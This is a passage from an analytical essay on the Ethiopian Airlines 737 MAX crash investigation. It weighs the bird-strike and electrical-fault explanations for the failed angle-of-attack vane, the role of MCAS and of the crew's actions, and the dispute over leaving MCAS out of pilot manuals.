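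The Ethiopian case starts with the aircraft's history. In early December 2018, less than a month after delivery, pilots reported altitude readings that jumped and an unexpected roll with the autopilot engaged. In the last days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, shut itself down, and the captain's power outlet did not work. The bureau points out that a bird strike can't explain any of these problems.

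Investigators also looked for evidence of a bird strike. They twice walked about 3,000 feet of the 12,400-foot runway and the ground beside it, near where the readings began to diverge, and found neither bird remains nor pieces of the vane. The airport's bird-control staff said they had found nothing either. The bureau also criticised laboratory work by Collins, the sensor's maker, for ignoring other possible causes, such as damaged wiring, poor grounding and electrical interference.

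BEA, by contrast, reports that Collins combined wind tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the sensor could break, and concluded that only an impact could have produced the recorded data. The vane separated at its hub, and the wires to its heater broke. Collins presented these results in Addis Ababa in September 2019. The NTSB says it gave the Ethiopian investigation bureau evidence for an impact, and that the final report left it out.

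An impact seems much more likely because it explains both the sudden jump to 74.5 degrees and the loss of the heater. A heater that stopped working would not make a vane swing by 60 degrees in under a second. An electrical fault could disturb the heater and the signal together, but the bureau lists only possibilities that Collins might have examined, and nobody found such a fault. The earlier problems also fit this explanation poorly. One of the December reports concerned the altitude displays on both sides, which a fault in the left vane alone would not explain. The maintenance log shows no repeat of these problems in the three months before the crash.

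The search is weak evidence against a bird strike. Investigators covered about a quarter of the runway's length, and the aircraft was already in the air and moving fast, so anything it hit could have landed elsewhere. Staff also told the bureau that they remove dead birds immediately to avoid attracting scavengers, though they said they had found none that day.

Every party had a stake in the findings. A faulty sensor would have embarrassed Collins, and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* observes that the errors the NTSB identified all seem to favour Ethiopian Airlines, its pilots or the airport authority at Boeing's expense. BEA's agreement on this point is more persuasive because it had less reason than the NTSB to protect an American manufacturer.

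*Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed* links the two crashes through production quality, since the Lion Air aircraft was also nearly new and had electrical faults. It correctly adds that a badly calibrated replacement sensor can't explain the earlier faults, but the failure of the original sensor can explain at least the speed and altitude problems, which stopped once the engineer replaced it. The House Transportation Committee devoted a chapter to production pressure at the Renton factory, so concern about quality there is reasonable. But the known defect on the Lion Air aircraft was inside a part from a supplier, and nobody has found a defect that broke the Ethiopian aircraft's vane.

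If the bureau were right, Boeing's factory would have contributed to the crash, and the company would have had to look for the same defect on other aircraft. The conclusions about MCAS would stay the same, because whether a bird or a bad wire produced the false reading, MCAS acted on it without checking the other vane. In a passage quoted by AirInsight, the bureau argues that MCAS and the lack of training did not "trigger" the accident, because the sensor's failure did. The sensor did fail first, but a Why-Because graph would include both its failure and MCAS, since the aircraft would probably have landed safely if either had been absent.

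BEA accepts the bureau's findings about MCAS but thinks the report neglects the crew's actions. It wanted the contributing factors to include the pilots' failure to carry out the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures, the captain's insistence on engaging the autopilot, too little use of electric trim, and the failure to reduce thrust. Without some of these, the crash might have been avoided. For example, at a lower speed the pilots might have been able to turn the hand wheel. The flaws in MCAS are still among the causes, because the crew's mistakes became fatal only when MCAS activated.

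### Leaving MCAS out of the manuals

The Ethiopian bureau also faults Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the manuals and not telling operators about it early enough, a criticism that the NTSB disputes.

Bergstra and Burgess defend, in principle, not telling pilots about MCAS. They think designers should give pilots as little information as possible, since pilots in trouble need to choose quickly between a few actions. In their view, a designer could reasonably aim for a function that behaves so well that pilots needn't know it exists. They also doubt that poor training would count as a failure of software engineering.

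The FAA took a similar view of what pilots need to know, even after both crashes. In a May 2019 letter, which it published with Pasztor's, it told Boeing that the revised MCAS by itself was not "predictable and unambiguous", as the rules for flight deck equipment require. It suggested describing MCAS together with the ordinary speed trim and making clear that pilots needn't tell them apart.

The argument that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS works for software that behaves well when its sensors fail. The original MCAS did not, and Boeing undercut its own argument by relying mainly on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction when it rated the hazard. The omission was therefore connected to the safety analysis, even though the people who wrote the code had no part in it.

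For Lion Air, the omission of MCAS from the manual passes all three questions. With a description of it, the captain would have known that the system could keep trimming the nose down with the flaps up, which he spent more than five minutes fighting. He might at least have mentioned the trim when he handed over control. Bergstra and Burgess also think full information would have improved that crew's chances.

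The case is much weaker for the Ethiopian flight. The airline's records list the FAA's directive on false sensor readings as added to the aircraft's flight manual on 8 November 2018, a week before delivery. The directive described the repeated nose-down trim without naming MCAS. On the voice recording, the first officer suggested the cutout switches less than a minute after the flaps came up, and the captain agreed at once. By then the crew had the remedy Boeing recommended, but it failed because they could not turn the trim wheel by hand.

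The pilots may still not have understood what they had read. BEA says that Ethiopian Airlines distributed the MCAS information only through Logipad, an electronic document system that gave the airline no way to check that crews had read and understood it. Bergstra and Burgess suggest that a crew who knew the exact timing of MCAS might have used the electric trim to stop each command before it began, but they call this a "highly laudable achievement" rather than something to expect of a professional pilot. Describing MCAS in the original manual would have added little to the information this crew had from the directive, unless Boeing had also explained that the hand wheel might not move at high speed.
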